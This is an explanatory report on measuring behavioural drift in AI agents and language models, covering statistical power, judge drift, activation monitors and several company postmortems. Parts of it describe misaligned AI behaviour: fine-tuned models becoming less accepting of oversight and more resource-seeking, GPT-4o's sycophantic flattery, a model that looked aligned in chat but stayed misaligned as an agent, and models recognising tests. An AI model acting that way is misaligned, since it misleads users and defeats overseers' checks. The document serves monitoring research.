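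A rule that is missing after compaction can warn of a violation before it happens. Agents broke the rule in none of the 90 sessions where a judge found that it had survived compaction, and in 38% of the 315 sessions where a judge found that it had not. These figures include sessions with hostile text designed to get the rule removed. Judges did not always agree on whether a rule had survived, and one answered "dropped" every time. If the shop reinserts its rules word for word, it can check for them with a text search.

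### The Agent Stability Index

*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) proposes the Agent Stability Index for systems in which several agents work together. The index combines 12 signals into one number. Each signal is scored from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfect stability, and signals within a group have equal weight.

| Group | Weight | Signals |
|---|---|---|
| Response consistency | 0.30 | Similarity of answers, reasoning steps, accuracy of stated confidence |
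| Tool use | 0.25 | Mix of tools, order of calls, settings used |
| Coordination | 0.25 | Agreement between agents, messages per handover, division of roles |
| Behavioural boundaries | 0.20 | Length of answers, new kinds of error, human interventions |

The first 20 interactions serve as the baseline, and later readings come from windows of 50. An index below 0.75 for three windows in a row counts as drift.

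Any combined score dilutes its signals, but these weights also prevent any single signal from raising an alarm when the rest of the system is stable. Human interventions count for one third of 0.20, or about 0.067, so if that signal fell from 1 to 0 while the others stayed perfect, the index would still be 0.93. Even if all three tool signals fell to 0, the index would be exactly 0.75, which is not below the threshold. The refund shop also has only one agent, so it has no coordination to measure.

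Rath reports that drift began after a median of 73 interactions in 847 simulated workflows. This figure depends on how the simulation makes agents change and on the threshold that defines drift, which is 0.85 here but 0.75 for the alarm and 0.70 for the analysis of types of drift. Operators therefore can't treat 73 interactions as a safe limit for deployed agents.

Drift also speeds up in the simulation. The index falls by 0.08 per 50 interactions over the first 100, and by 0.19 per 50 between interactions 300 and 400. Those two stretches alone would lower it by 0.54. But the paper also reports that the four groups of signals lose 45% to 46% of their value over 500 interactions, which would lower the index by at most 0.46. Both claims can't be right unless the index rises in between, and the paper describes a steady decline.

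### Does drift compound or settle?

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Drift No More?* that divergence levels off instead of growing without limit. They gave each test model and a reference model, GPT-4.1, the same conversation and calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their next-token probabilities. In one task, models repeatedly rewrote a passage as three formal bullet points while the user pushed for a more casual style. In another, based on the τ-bench customer-service tasks, the models played customers instead of agents.

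The researchers modelled the change in divergence D from one turn to the next as

change in D = a + b × D + noise

If b is negative, divergence tends to fall when it is high and rise when it is low, and the level it settles at is −a/b. For Llama 3.1 8B, a was 29.2 and b was −1.43, so that level was about 20.4.

A negative slope is weak evidence of a force that pulls the model back. If D varied randomly around a fixed average, independently at each turn, a lower reading would still usually follow a high one, and the slope would be about −1. Without reminders of the goal, the estimates for the three models in this analysis were −0.96, −1.05 and −1.43. Each estimate is based on only seven changes, because the rewriting task lasted eight turns. For Llama 3.1 8B with reminders, the slope was −2.44. Under the researchers' equation, this means each departure from the average would lead to one 44%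 larger in the opposite direction, so D would never settle.

Llama and GPT-4.1 may write differently from the start, so a constant gap between them is not behavioural drift. If both models drifted in the same way, the divergence between them might not change. The paper also gives inconsistent figures for GPT-4.1's own divergence, which is below 0.05 in one place, about 0.7 in another and 1.8 in a third.

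There is better evidence that reminders help. In the customer-service conversations, they reduced average divergence by 6% to 12% and raised a judge's ratings by about half a point or more on a five-point scale. But in the rewriting task, the estimated level for Llama 3.1 70B rose slightly with reminders, from 14.8 to 15.7.

The strongest evidence that drift compounds comes from Chen, who found that violations rose from 0% to 78% over four rounds of compaction. Violations could reach that level without each round doing more damage than the last. If every round caused violations in about 32% of the sessions that had none so far, the total would reach 78% after four rounds, with smaller increases each time. The rise must eventually slow, because an agent that has lost a rule can't lose it again and will behave roughly like one that never had it.

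The two results are therefore compatible. In the rewriting task, the constraints stayed in the model's standing instructions, so it could return to them at any turn. Compaction can remove a rule permanently, leaving nothing in the context to lead the agent back to it. It is still unknown whether drift speeds up over hundreds of steps in real agents, because Dongre and colleagues studied short conversations and Rath used a simulation. Researchers could test this by giving real agents matched requests at many points in long tasks, with compaction in only some sessions.

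### A score taken from the user's prompt

Nautilus Compass (Wang, 2026), a tool for coding agents, checks the user's prompts for drift by comparing each one with short anchor texts. Positive anchors describe good practice, such as checking that a website works after an update, and negative anchors describe mistakes, such as putting a password in the code. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, and the tool measures how similar the lists are.

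The score is the average similarity to the three closest positive anchors minus the average similarity to the three closest negative ones, with adjustable weights. If these averages are 0.46 and 0.50, the score is −0.04. The tool then assigns one of three bands:

- Aligned, if the score is above 0.05.
- Deviation, if it is below −0.032 or the similarity to any one negative anchor is at least 0.538.
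- Neutral in all other cases.

In the deviation band, the tool adds a warning to the agent's context.

This score is used to detect risky requests and does not measure the agent's behaviour. If a provider replaced a model that checks its work with one that invents results, the scores would not change unless users began writing differently. A trend in the scores is therefore closer to data drift than to behavioural drift. Applying the formula to the agent's replies would bring it closer to measuring behaviour, but that version would need its own validation.

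The evidence for the score's accuracy is also limited. On 100 prompts written for the test, half of them labelled as deviations, the score had an AUC of 0.92. But Wang had used errors on those prompts to write ten new negative anchors, which raised the AUC from 0.84, and acknowledges that 0.92 does not estimate performance on new prompts. In the abstract, Wang claims an AUC of 0.83 on separate prompts from real sessions, but the section on that test lists the results as forthcoming.

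Another experiment tested whether the warnings changed what agents did. Six models answered 20 risky prompts with and without the warning, and a seventh model scored the answers for safety. The average score rose from 0.830 to 0.840, a difference well within what chance could produce. Of the four kinds of behaviour scored, only resistance to inventing past agreements improved significantly, from 0.800 to 0.871 (p < 0.05). A Bonferroni correction for four tests would raise that p-value to about 0.12.

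Hafez and colleagues propose a measure that uses the agent's replies. It estimates how much of the remaining uncertainty about the next message disappears once the latest one is known. If the refund agent began giving every customer the same answer, customers' messages would no longer help predict its replies. Replacing messages with others from the same conversation reduced the measure by 87% to 92%, so it responds to how messages and replies fit together. However, only 25 of 58 conversations between a person and a model gave a clear reading for the model's side, and all 58 involved the same person. The researchers did not test the measure on known cases of drift, so its false-alarm rate and its power to detect drift are unknown.

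## When is "no drift detected" good evidence that nothing changed?

A test that finds no drift is good evidence of stability only if it would probably have found any drift large enough to matter. Suppose the shop replays ten stored requests that its agent approved at launch, and the agent approves all ten again. If the agent now wrongly refuses such requests 10% of the time, it would still approve all ten about 35% of the time.

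*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, a preprint by Jerry Kaplan, works out how small a change a behavioural test can detect. Kaplan deliberately caused drift of known strength in two language models and measured how much of it his test detected.

### Drift in known doses

Kaplan tested two small open models. Qwen3.5-9B can reason in writing before it answers, while Llama 3.1 8B Instruct has no reasoning phase. He used three sets of questions, which he calls batteries:

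- Self-interest: does the model decline chances to gain more resources, access or autonomy than its task needs? (30 questions, each in six wordings)
- Oversight: does it accept being stopped or modified? (30 questions, each in six wordings)
- Harmful requests: does it refuse them? (35 questions from HarmBench, an established benchmark, in one wording each)

A judge, Llama-3.3-70B, sorted the answers into aligned and not aligned. Hedged answers counted as not aligned.

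To cause drift, Kaplan fine-tuned the models on 6,000 medical questions and answers. In some versions all the answers were correct, and in others he replaced between 1% and 100% of them with subtly harmful advice. Every version got the same questions and the same amount of training. He compared the versions trained on harmful advice with the one trained only on correct advice, because fine-tuning can change behaviour even when the data are harmless. Training on correct advice alone lowered Llama's refusal rate for harmful requests by 19 percentage points.

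All the comparisons paired each answer with the other version's answer to the same wording. As a null test, each version also answered everything twice. On self-interest, a version's two sets of answers typically differed by about 3 points, and the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of 40 tests, the number expected by chance.

Little of this noise came from the judge. When it scored 600 answers a second time, it gave 98.5% of them the same label. In the self-interest comparisons, it accounted for 2% to 16% of the variability, while the models' own randomness accounted for 73% to 96%. Adding questions would therefore improve precision more than using a better judge. But consistent labels can still be wrong. On medical advice, the judge labelled only 77% of the answers known to be harmful as harmful.

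### The smallest drift a test can find

The minimum detectable drift is the smallest change that a test would find with a stated probability, usually 80%. A two-sided test at the 5% level reports a change when the measured difference is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true difference is exactly 1.96 standard errors, chance pushes the measurement below that limit half the time. For an 80% chance of detection, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger:

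minimum detectable drift = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error = 2.8 × standard error

The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so halving the minimum detectable drift takes four times as many questions. An operator who wants a 90% chance of detection has to multiply the minimum detectable drift by 1.16.

For paired yes-or-no decisions, the standard error is roughly √(f/n), where f is the flip rate and n is the number of cases. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), an audit of AI models that answer questions about videos, uses this approximation. The shop's null test had a flip rate of 5% on 200 requests, so the minimum detectable drift is 2.8 × √(0.05/200), or 4.4 points in the approval rate. At week 8's flip rate of 12%, the minimum is 6.9 points. Effects are missed more often than found only below 1.96 standard errors, or about 70% of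 the minimum, although the audit uses the full minimum as the cutoff.

The minimum varies a lot. *MedHELM* (2025), a collection of medical benchmarks for language models, calculates it for comparisons of two models and gets 0.8 points on one benchmark and 8.7 on another. The table shows some of Kaplan's figures, in percentage points.

| Comparison | Self-interest | Oversight | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
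| Qwen with reasoning, 75% harmful data against 0% | 3.2 | 5.7 | 14.7 |
| Qwen without reasoning, 25% against 0% | 8.0 | 8.7 | 21.7 |
| Llama, 0% against the original model | 10.8 | 11.3 | 19.6 |

Qwen with reasoning gives the aligned answer on self-interest about 95% of the time, so its answers vary little and a small drift is detectable. The other models' answers vary more, so detecting a 5-point drift in them would take 50 to 140 questions instead of 30. The harmful-request battery could easily miss a drift of 10 points in any of them.

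Rare behaviour needs far more data. Suppose a model's rate of misaligned answers rises from 0.4% to 0.9%. In 1,000 answers from each version, one would expect four misaligned answers before the change and nine after it, and chance alone moves such counts by two or three. The number of independent answers needed from each version is

2.8² × [0.004 × 0.996 + 0.009 × 0.991]/0.005² ≈ 4,000

In Kaplan's data, answers to different wordings of the same question were correlated, which multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three. A threefold increase would raise the requirement to about 12,000. He points out that Betley and colleagues' well-known test of misalignment after fine-tuning has only eight questions. Asking each one thousands of times would measure the model's answers to those eight very precisely but reveal little about its answers to other questions.

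### How much change could still be there

When a test finds nothing, an equivalence bound gives the size of the drift that it can't rule out. The bound is the smallest range around zero that contains the whole 90% confidence interval. (The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the claim involves two tests, one for a rise and one for a fall, each at the 5% level.)

In Kaplan, when both models could reason, Qwen trained on 75% harmful data scored 1.2 points lower on self-interest than the version trained on correct advice. The difference is not statistically significant, and its 90% interval runs from −2.9 to +0.9. Since the drop is plausibly no larger than 2.9 points, this is fairly good evidence that the answers barely changed. Without reasoning, the version trained on 25% harmful data scored 4.7 points lower than the correct-advice version. That difference is not significant either, but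 the drop could plausibly be as large as 9.2 points, so the result is hardly evidence of stability.

Even the first bound is too narrow, because it doesn't include variation between server instances. Kaplan measured the two versions on different instances, and the original model's scores varied by up to about 3 points between instances. He also calculated the bounds after the experiments, with a reference range of ±5 points that he hadn't set as a bound in advance.

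An operator who wants to claim that nothing changed should first choose an acceptable range, then collect enough cases to show that any change falls within it. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) sets out such a check for claims that a compressed model performs as well as the original. It labels a claim underpowered if the sample was too small to show that accuracy had stayed within 2 points, or within the margin stated in the claim. With a flip rate of 5% and no real change, the shop would need about 1,070 requests, far more than the 200 it has stored, for an 80% chance of showing that its approval rate had stayed within 2 points.

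### The drift that reasoning hid

Kaplan's main finding is that a precise test can miss a large change when the change appears only under another setting. The table shows the percentage-point change in aligned answers on self-interest, relative to the version trained on correct advice, and the share of new medical questions that the model answered harmfully.

| Share of harmful training data | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
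|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest, Qwen with reasoning | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Self-interest, Qwen without reasoning | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Self-interest, Llama | – | – | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |
| Harmful medical answers, Qwen with reasoning | 0% | 0% | 2% | 4% | 7% |
| Harmful medical answers, Qwen without reasoning | 8% | 25% | 42% | 51% | 54% |

When 75% of the data was harmful, a test with reasoning on would have passed a model whose aligned answers fell by 30 points once reasoning was off. The weights were the same in both tests. Operators often shorten or disable reasoning to save time and money, so Kaplan recommends testing with reasoning on and off.

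Very little reasoning was enough to hide most of the drift. In a separate experiment at the same dose, the drift was 21 points with no reasoning and 5 points after 256 tokens of reasoning, even though Kaplan usually cut the model off before it had finished. Misaligned reasoning followed by an aligned answer occurred in fewer than 2% of replies, so the model was not reaching a selfish conclusion and then disguising it.

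He offers three explanations, which could all be partly right. One is that the training examples contained no reasoning, so they may have changed mainly how the model answers directly. Another is that reasoning may let the model's original safety training take effect again. Replacing the reasoning with 256 tokens of dots or a repeated sentence gave some support to both. At 75% harmful data, the drift was 23 points without reasoning, 15 with this filler and 5 with the model's own reasoning. Having a reasoning phase seems to help, but its content helps more. The filler's effect is uncertain, however, because the difference from no reasoning was statistically clear in only one of four comparisons.

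The third explanation is a ceiling effect. Reasoning raises every version's score, which leaves less room for differences at the top. A rough check is to treat the drift as a shift in a score behind each answer, as in the temperature formula. The shift that takes the aligned rate from 87.8% to 57.4% without reasoning would take it from 96.6% to about 84% with reasoning. The ceiling could shrink a 30-point drift to about 12 points, but not to 1 point.

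The drift may not have been hidden so completely. In the main experiment, whenever Qwen used up its 8,000 tokens without answering, Kaplan discarded the attempt and asked again. When he instead stopped the reasoning at 4,096 tokens and made the model answer, the version trained on 75% harmful data showed a detectable drift of about 4 points. The drift seems to be larger in the longest deliberations, many of which the main experiment left out.

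The study has other limits. Kaplan used a single training run for most of the doses. He also induced all the drift himself, so the study doesn't show how often a provider's ordinary updates cause drift that reasoning hides. Larger models may behave differently. Kaplan is the only author, and he labelled only 20 answers himself to check the judge. An AI assistant labelled those 20 and 40 more.

### What readings from inside the model add

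Anyone with access to a model's internals can look for drift there as well as in its answers. At each layer, a language model represents text as a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers look for a direction in these numbers that corresponds to a trait. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) does this for altruism in a Qwen model, using pairs of altruistic and non-altruistic responses. It averages the activations over each response, subtracts the non-altruistic average from the altruistic one in each pair, and averages these differences over all the pairs. The resulting persona vector points from non-altruistic towards altruistic activations.

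Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, use a similar method to follow models during fine-tuning. For each of seven traits, including honesty and power-seeking, they give the original model five instructions that express the trait and five that contradict it, each with 30 questions. The difference between the average activations gives a direction d. They then run 115 neutral prompts through each later version and record the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model writes anything. If h₀ is the average for the original model and hₖ the average for version k, the reading has changed by

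(hₖ − h₀) · d

which is how far the model has moved along that direction. A statistical model turns the seven changes into a predicted rate of misaligned answers. On 468 saved versions from three datasets it had not seen, the monitor missed 4 of 217 dangerous versions and raised false alarms on 5 of the 251 safe ones.

Kaplan ran this code on his own models with reasoning off. At 75% harmful data, Qwen's power-seeking reading had moved 71% of the way to its value at 100%, and its self-interest drift without reasoning had also reached 71% of its full size. The exact match is partly luck, because two training runs on the same data with different random seeds differed by 16% of the full shift. Even so, the readings rose steadily with the share of harmful data, while the answers after reasoning stayed almost the same.

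The readings are sensitive, but they are not specific to harmful change. Training on purely correct advice shifted Qwen's power-seeking reading, and training on harmful advice shifted it only about 1.5 times as far. But the version trained on correct advice had not become less aligned on self-interest. An operator who saw only the total movement could not tell whether it was harmful. Nghiem and colleagues found the same problem with advice about extreme sports, where harmless training moved Llama's readings 72% as far as dangerous training did. Their monitor still told the two apart by using the pattern across all seven traits instead of the total distance. It missed 6.2% of the dangerous versions and wrongly flagged 0.9% of the safe ones.

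The monitor can also miss dangerous changes. Without recalibration, one form of it missed every dangerous version of a larger Qwen model, and recalibrating reduced the misses to 16.4%. The monitor did not work reliably on models that were already misaligned when monitoring began. It also rarely gives advance warning. In 24 dangerous training runs, it raised the alarm before the behaviour crossed the danger threshold in four, at the same checkpoint in 16 and later in four.

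### Scores at the ceiling and overall averages

A score that starts near its maximum can hide changes in both directions. Kaplan also had a second judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, rate answers from 1 to 7, hoping to catch partial changes that a yes-or-no label would miss. With reasoning on, 97% of the answers from the version trained on correct advice already scored 7. When 75% of the training data was harmful, the average was only 0.02 lower.

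The minimum detectable drift can be misleading because it gets smaller as scores approach the maximum. This makes the test look more precise, but the same change in the model also moves the score by fewer points. An operator can detect the problem by checking what share of baseline scores are at the maximum, and can fix it by using harder or more ambiguous cases.

Kaplan's study also shows how an overall average can hide drift. In a preliminary run covering seven dispositions, fully harmful training lowered the overall aligned rate by only 2.6 points (interval −8.2 to +2.4), but the rate fell by about 18 points for self-interest and about 16 for oversight. If all seven dispositions counted equally and the other five stayed the same, those two falls would lower the average by about 5 points. A test with an interval that wide would miss a change of that size slightly more than half the time.

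Reporting each disposition separately reveals this kind of drift, but picking the largest of seven results tends to exaggerate it. Kaplan wrote new questions for the two dispositions he chose, and the self-interest drift shrank from 18 points to 12.

### A judge that changes

If the judge becomes more lenient while the system gets worse, the scores may not change. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three judges score the same machine-learning research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation, enough to hide a decline of that size in the system being judged.

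Mistral-Small 3.2 failed in a worse way, giving 93% of the proposals the same score. It still wrote a specific assessment of each proposal, and the defects it listed still distinguished good proposals from flawed ones. A monitor using that judge's scores would report high stability whatever happened to the system.

Zhang and Yang propose checking a new judge with about 200 scores on a fixed set of cases before relying on it. If the scores have bunched together, the operator should not use the new judge. If the cases have changed order by more than repeated scoring would explain, the operator has to score the old cases again. If every score has only shifted, an adjustment is enough. The fixed cases need to resemble the live ones, because Gemma 4 looked clearly stricter than Gemma 3 on specially chosen proposals but not on the wider set.

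New scoring instructions can worsen a judge's scoring as much as a new model can. *MOSS* (Nesen, Kanmanth Reddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that monitors product recommendations at the retailer Target. GPT-5's AUC as a judge fell from 0.836 to 0.528, barely better than guessing, when it was given instructions that the team had adapted for another judge, o3.

The stored answers with human ratings that Li used to detect changes in a judge can also show whether the judge or the product has changed. A change in the product can't affect those answers, so a growing gap between the judge's scores and the human ones suggests that the judge has changed. One rule attributes the change to the judge if this gap triggers an alarm before the main monitor does, or within a set number of items afterwards. When the judge was given stricter instructions, the rule with a window of 300 items correctly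 identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs on assistant answers and in all 240 on summaries. But if the product and the judge both change at about the same time, the rule still attributes the change only to the judge, and the operator could dismiss a real decline in the product.

Storing the system's answers avoids this. The operator can have one judge score the March and June answers together, so that any fixed bias in the judge affects both sets. Kaplan argues that the judge then doesn't need to be more capable than the model it scores, unless the judge cannot detect any of the change.

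### A baseline that follows the drift

Comparing each week only with the one before can hide a slow climb, as the launch example showed. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* distinguishes these sliding windows, which move with the data, from fixed windows and from growing windows that keep their starting point. A longer gap helps only a little, because with a baseline from four weeks earlier, a rise of half a point a week would never show as more than 2 points.

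Keeping the launch record as a fixed baseline solves this, but harmless changes also build up against it, so the alarm threshold has to rise and the test loses statistical power. *Q-TRACE* (2026) describes this problem in equipment that detects eavesdropping on quantum communication. A moving reference cancels slow harmless changes and shows sudden changes clearly, but an attack that grows slowly enough can evade it. *Q-TRACE* therefore uses both kinds of reference. Target's monitor also flags abrupt and gradual changes separately.

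Another option is to stop updating the baseline while current readings differ from it. *Finite-Cadence Refresh Equilibria for Streaming Prior-Anchored Ridge* (2026), a mathematical paper on models that learn from a stream of data, compares a fast average of recent errors with a slow one. Under a long drift, both eventually settle at the new level and the difference disappears. In one variant, the slow average updates only while the fast one is within a small margin of it, so a lasting drift freezes the slow average at the old level. However, if the shop's margin were 3 points, its 2-point gap would never freeze the baseline.

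A fixed baseline doesn't help if the operator recorded it after the drift began. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, accumulated dialogue caused a decline from the first turn, so the period used to define normal behaviour already included the decline. Control sessions without that early decline revealed the problem. An operator who needs to update a reference can at least test the old and new ones side by side first, as Wang's Nautilus Compass does with its anchor texts.

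### Models that recognize a test

A replay will also find no drift if the model recognizes the stored cases as a test and keeps its old behaviour only for them. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the most advanced models can often tell when someone is evaluating them. The paper's software also measures how recognizable a particular set of questions is, so a developer can check its own test.

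A model that recognizes a test doesn't necessarily act differently. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) ran eight experiments on 37 open models and found that only one of 15 correlations between different measures of test awareness was significant. It concludes that the measures capture largely separate traits. But as with a finding of "no drift", the study could have missed real correlations. If each correlation used all 37 models, the study had less than an 80% chance of detecting any correlation weaker than about 0.45.

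Kaplan's evidence on whether recognising the test affected his results is ambiguous. His judges rated the questions 6 out of 7, on average, for how much they looked like a test. The original Qwen and the versions trained on medical advice mentioned being tested in their reasoning on 11% to 15% of questions. When Kaplan placed 100 harmful medical exchanges in the original model's prompt, without any training, this rose to 75%, and the answers showed no drift. Kaplan takes this as some reassurance that recognition did not distort his results, but the same result would appear if the model had behaved well because it noticed the test.

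Testing a system in the format that customers use can reveal some of the behaviour that a recognizable test hides. Kaplan cites work by MacDiarmid and colleagues on a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. After further safety training on chat-style prompts, it looked aligned in chat tests but remained misaligned when it worked as an agent. The refund shop could replay real requests with the usual tools and compare the results with matched live cases. If live decisions have changed and replayed ones have not, the system may be recognizing the replays as tests, or the live tools and customers may have changed in ways that the replay leaves out.

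## Why does a signal show that something changed, and not that it broke?

A drift alarm indicates that recent behaviour probably differs from the baseline. To decide how to respond, the operator has to answer four questions, each of which needs different evidence.

| Question | What can answer it |
|---|---|
| Did behaviour change? | A comparison with the noise floor |
| By how much? | The flip rate or another measured gap, with its margin of error |
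| Did anyone intend the change? | The records of the people who run the system |
| Does it do harm? | A standard for judging the decisions, such as the refund policy, and the effects on customers |

In the shop's live requests, refund approvals for faulty goods rose from 50% to 65%. This indicates that the agent has become more lenient, and roughly by how much, but not whether a manager asked for the change last month or whether the extra refunds go to customers who deserve them. Knowing whether the change was deliberate wouldn't settle whether it did harm. The effect can also differ between users. For example, the formatting marks GPT-4 added in 2023 helped people using chat but broke programs that relied on its output.

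### How often an alarm marks harm

Suppose the refund agent changes harmfully in 2% of weeks, changes harmlessly in 10%, and stays the same in the other 88%. The shop's detector catches 80% of changes of either kind and raises a false alarm in 5% of unchanged weeks. The table shows the expected results over 1,000 weeks.

| | Weeks | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful change | 20 | 16 |
| Harmless change | 100 | 80 |
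| No change | 880 | 44 |
| Total | 1,000 | 140 |

Of the 140 alarms, 96 (69%) mark a real change, but only 16 (11%) mark a harmful one. An alarm is still useful, because it raises the probability of harm from 2% to 11%. In a week without an alarm, that probability falls to about 0.5%.

A better detector hardly improves these odds. One that caught every change and never gave a false alarm would raise 120 alarms, and 20 of them (17%) would mark a harmful change, because that is the share of changes that are harmful. Checking each alarm on a fresh sample of cases also helps little. If the second sample is independent of the first, it confirms about 79 of the 140 alarms. Of those, 97% mark a real change, but only 16% mark a harmful one.

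The size of a change would help distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones if harmful changes tended to be larger. A stricter limit might then catch 80% of harmful changes but only 20% of harmless ones, with false alarms in 1% of unchanged weeks, and about 36% of alarms would come from harmful changes. In the cases that follow, however, some harmful changes produced small differences in the measurements, and a mostly harmless one produced a large difference. All four accounts come from the companies responsible, which tend to publish them after users complain, so they can't be used to estimate how common harmful changes are.

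### Serving faults at Anthropic in 2025

In August and early September 2025, three faults in the software that serves Claude, Anthropic's language model, made some of its answers worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes them:

- From August 5, some requests to the Claude Sonnet 4 model went to servers set up for much longer texts. This affected 0.8% of its requests at first. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic between servers increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31.
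- From August 25, a wrong setting occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should rarely appear. A user who asked a question in English might find a Thai word in the answer.
- A rewrite of the code that chooses tokens exposed a fault in the compiler, the software that translates programs into instructions for the chips. The most probable token sometimes dropped out of consideration.

The signal was user complaints, which began in early August. Anthropic couldn't distinguish them from the normal variation in feedback and didn't open an investigation until late August. Its benchmarks, spot checks and trial releases to small groups had not revealed the problem. Anthropic attributes this partly to noisy tests and partly to Claude's ability to recover from isolated mistakes.

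Misrouting that affects 0.8% of requests would be hard to detect even with a good test. Suppose misrouted requests succeeded at some task 50% of the time instead of 80%. The overall success rate would fall by only 0.24 percentage points, and an operator would need about 440,000 independent attempts before the change and another 440,000 after it for an 80% chance of noticing. If 16% of requests were misrouted, about 1,200 attempts before and 1,200 after would be enough. But even a very large test wouldn't reveal the fault if its requests didn't pass through the faulty part of the live system. Anthropic has since promised to run quality tests continuously on its production systems.

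The fault also affected users unevenly, which the overall rate did not show. Once a user's request had gone to the wrong server, their follow-up requests were likely to go there too. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period had at least one message misrouted. Some users therefore had much worse service while others noticed nothing, so their reports conflicted. Counting failures per user would probably have revealed this pattern sooner than averaging over all requests.

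Engineers traced specific faults to confirm that something had broken. For the compiler fault, they wrote a short program that gave the right answer on ordinary processors and the wrong one on the specialized chips. Users' examples helped isolate the problems, especially because Anthropic's privacy rules limit engineers' access to conversations users haven't reported.

### An update that users liked

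On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI knew it had changed the model but not whether the change was harmful, and most of the measurements wrongly indicated that it wasn't.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update's results on standard tests generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and others the old one, users seemed to like the update. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and released the update.

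The favourable A/B result was weaker evidence than it seemed because the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in training, and OpenAI's A/B tests include the same kind of ratings among their measures. A model trained to earn approval will tend to score well on a measure of approval, whether or not its answers are good for people. OpenAI believes that the changes, which had each looked beneficial on their own, together weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

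From two days of live use and feedback, OpenAI had concluded by Sunday, April 27, that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the harm, then began restoring the previous version on Monday. OpenAI also based its judgement on its Model Spec, a written statement of how its models should behave, which discourages sycophancy.

OpenAI now says that it will block a release based on testers' impressions even when the A/B tests look good. That would have prevented this mistake, but testers' impressions can also raise false alarms. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, and its account doesn't include how often testers had misgivings about the updates that turned out well.

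### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, traces a month of complaints to three changes.

| Date | Change | Unforeseen effect | Ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 4 | Lower default level of reasoning, to shorten long waits | None in kind, but users minded the loss of quality more than expected | April 7 |
| March 26 | Deletion of old reasoning when a user resumed a session after more than an hour | A bug repeated the deletion at every later turn, so the agent forgot why it had acted | April 10 |
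| April 16 | An instruction to keep answers short | Worse coding | April 20 |

Users' reports changed again, but at first neither Anthropic's tests nor its staff's own use of the product reproduced the problems. Two unrelated experiments made the bug in the second change hard to reproduce. The bug had also passed code reviews and several kinds of automated test, and it appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour.

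At least two other signals moved, including the order of the agent's actions. Stella Laurenzo examined 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls, and found that the agent had shifted from researching first to editing first and that its reasoning had become shallower. InfoQ (2026) reports that her findings closely match the symptoms, although Anthropic's account doesn't confirm all of her claims. The shift is good evidence of a change, but it doesn't identify the cause, which could be less reasoning by default, forgotten reasoning or a different mix of tasks.

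The other signal was that some users reached their usage limits unexpectedly fast. The bug altered the conversation at every turn, so the servers couldn't reuse their stored copy of it, and Anthropic believes this is why the limits ran out early. The share of requests that reuse stored text, an ordinary infrastructure measure, could therefore have pointed to a fault in behaviour.

Each problem needed a different kind of evidence. For the instruction about length, engineers removed lines from the standing instructions and measured the effect of each, using a wider set of tests than they had used before release. One test showed a 3% drop for two models. For the bug, they had to find the error in the code, which took more than a week.

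The lower default was a deliberate choice, so there was no error to find. Anthropic's tests had already shown slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits, and the company told users about the change at the time. It reversed the decision because users preferred better answers to faster ones. In the same account, Anthropic says it never intentionally degrades its models. Whether the lower default counts as an exception depends on how one weighs speed against quality, which cannot be settled by measuring the model's behaviour.

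### More goblins, but no failing test

An unintended change can be large and do almost no damage. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) recounts that users complained GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar after its release in November 2025. A safety researcher who had noticed some odd metaphors asked colleagues to include "goblin" and "gremlin" in their check. They found that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and of "gremlin" by 52%. No test score had collapsed, and OpenAI did not find the numbers especially alarming. A 175% rise can also be small in absolute terms, for example from 4 answers in 100,000 to 11.

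After a bigger increase in mentions of goblins with GPT-5.4, OpenAI found that ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of those mentions. Nerdy responses therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often, on average, as other responses. During training, the reward for the Nerdy style had scored answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" above other answers to the same task in 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI examined. The habit then spread to answers without that style.

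Goblins in a model's metaphors are at worst annoying, but the mechanism that put them there could also cause more serious changes. If a reward meant for one style can change answers in another, a habit such as flattery could spread the same way. The cause of a harmless drift can therefore be worth investigating, even if nobody would roll back a model because of the drift itself.

### When one event is enough

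Some failures are clear from a single case. If the agent must never issue a refund above £200 without a human involved, one £300 refund issued by the agent alone breaks the rule. The shop doesn't need a baseline or a significance test to show this, and base rates hardly matter because a program that reads the payment log will almost never report such a refund wrongly. The same applied to the Thai words in Claude's answers. Anthropic has since added tests for unexpected characters to its release process, and these can catch a fault that an average quality score would miss.

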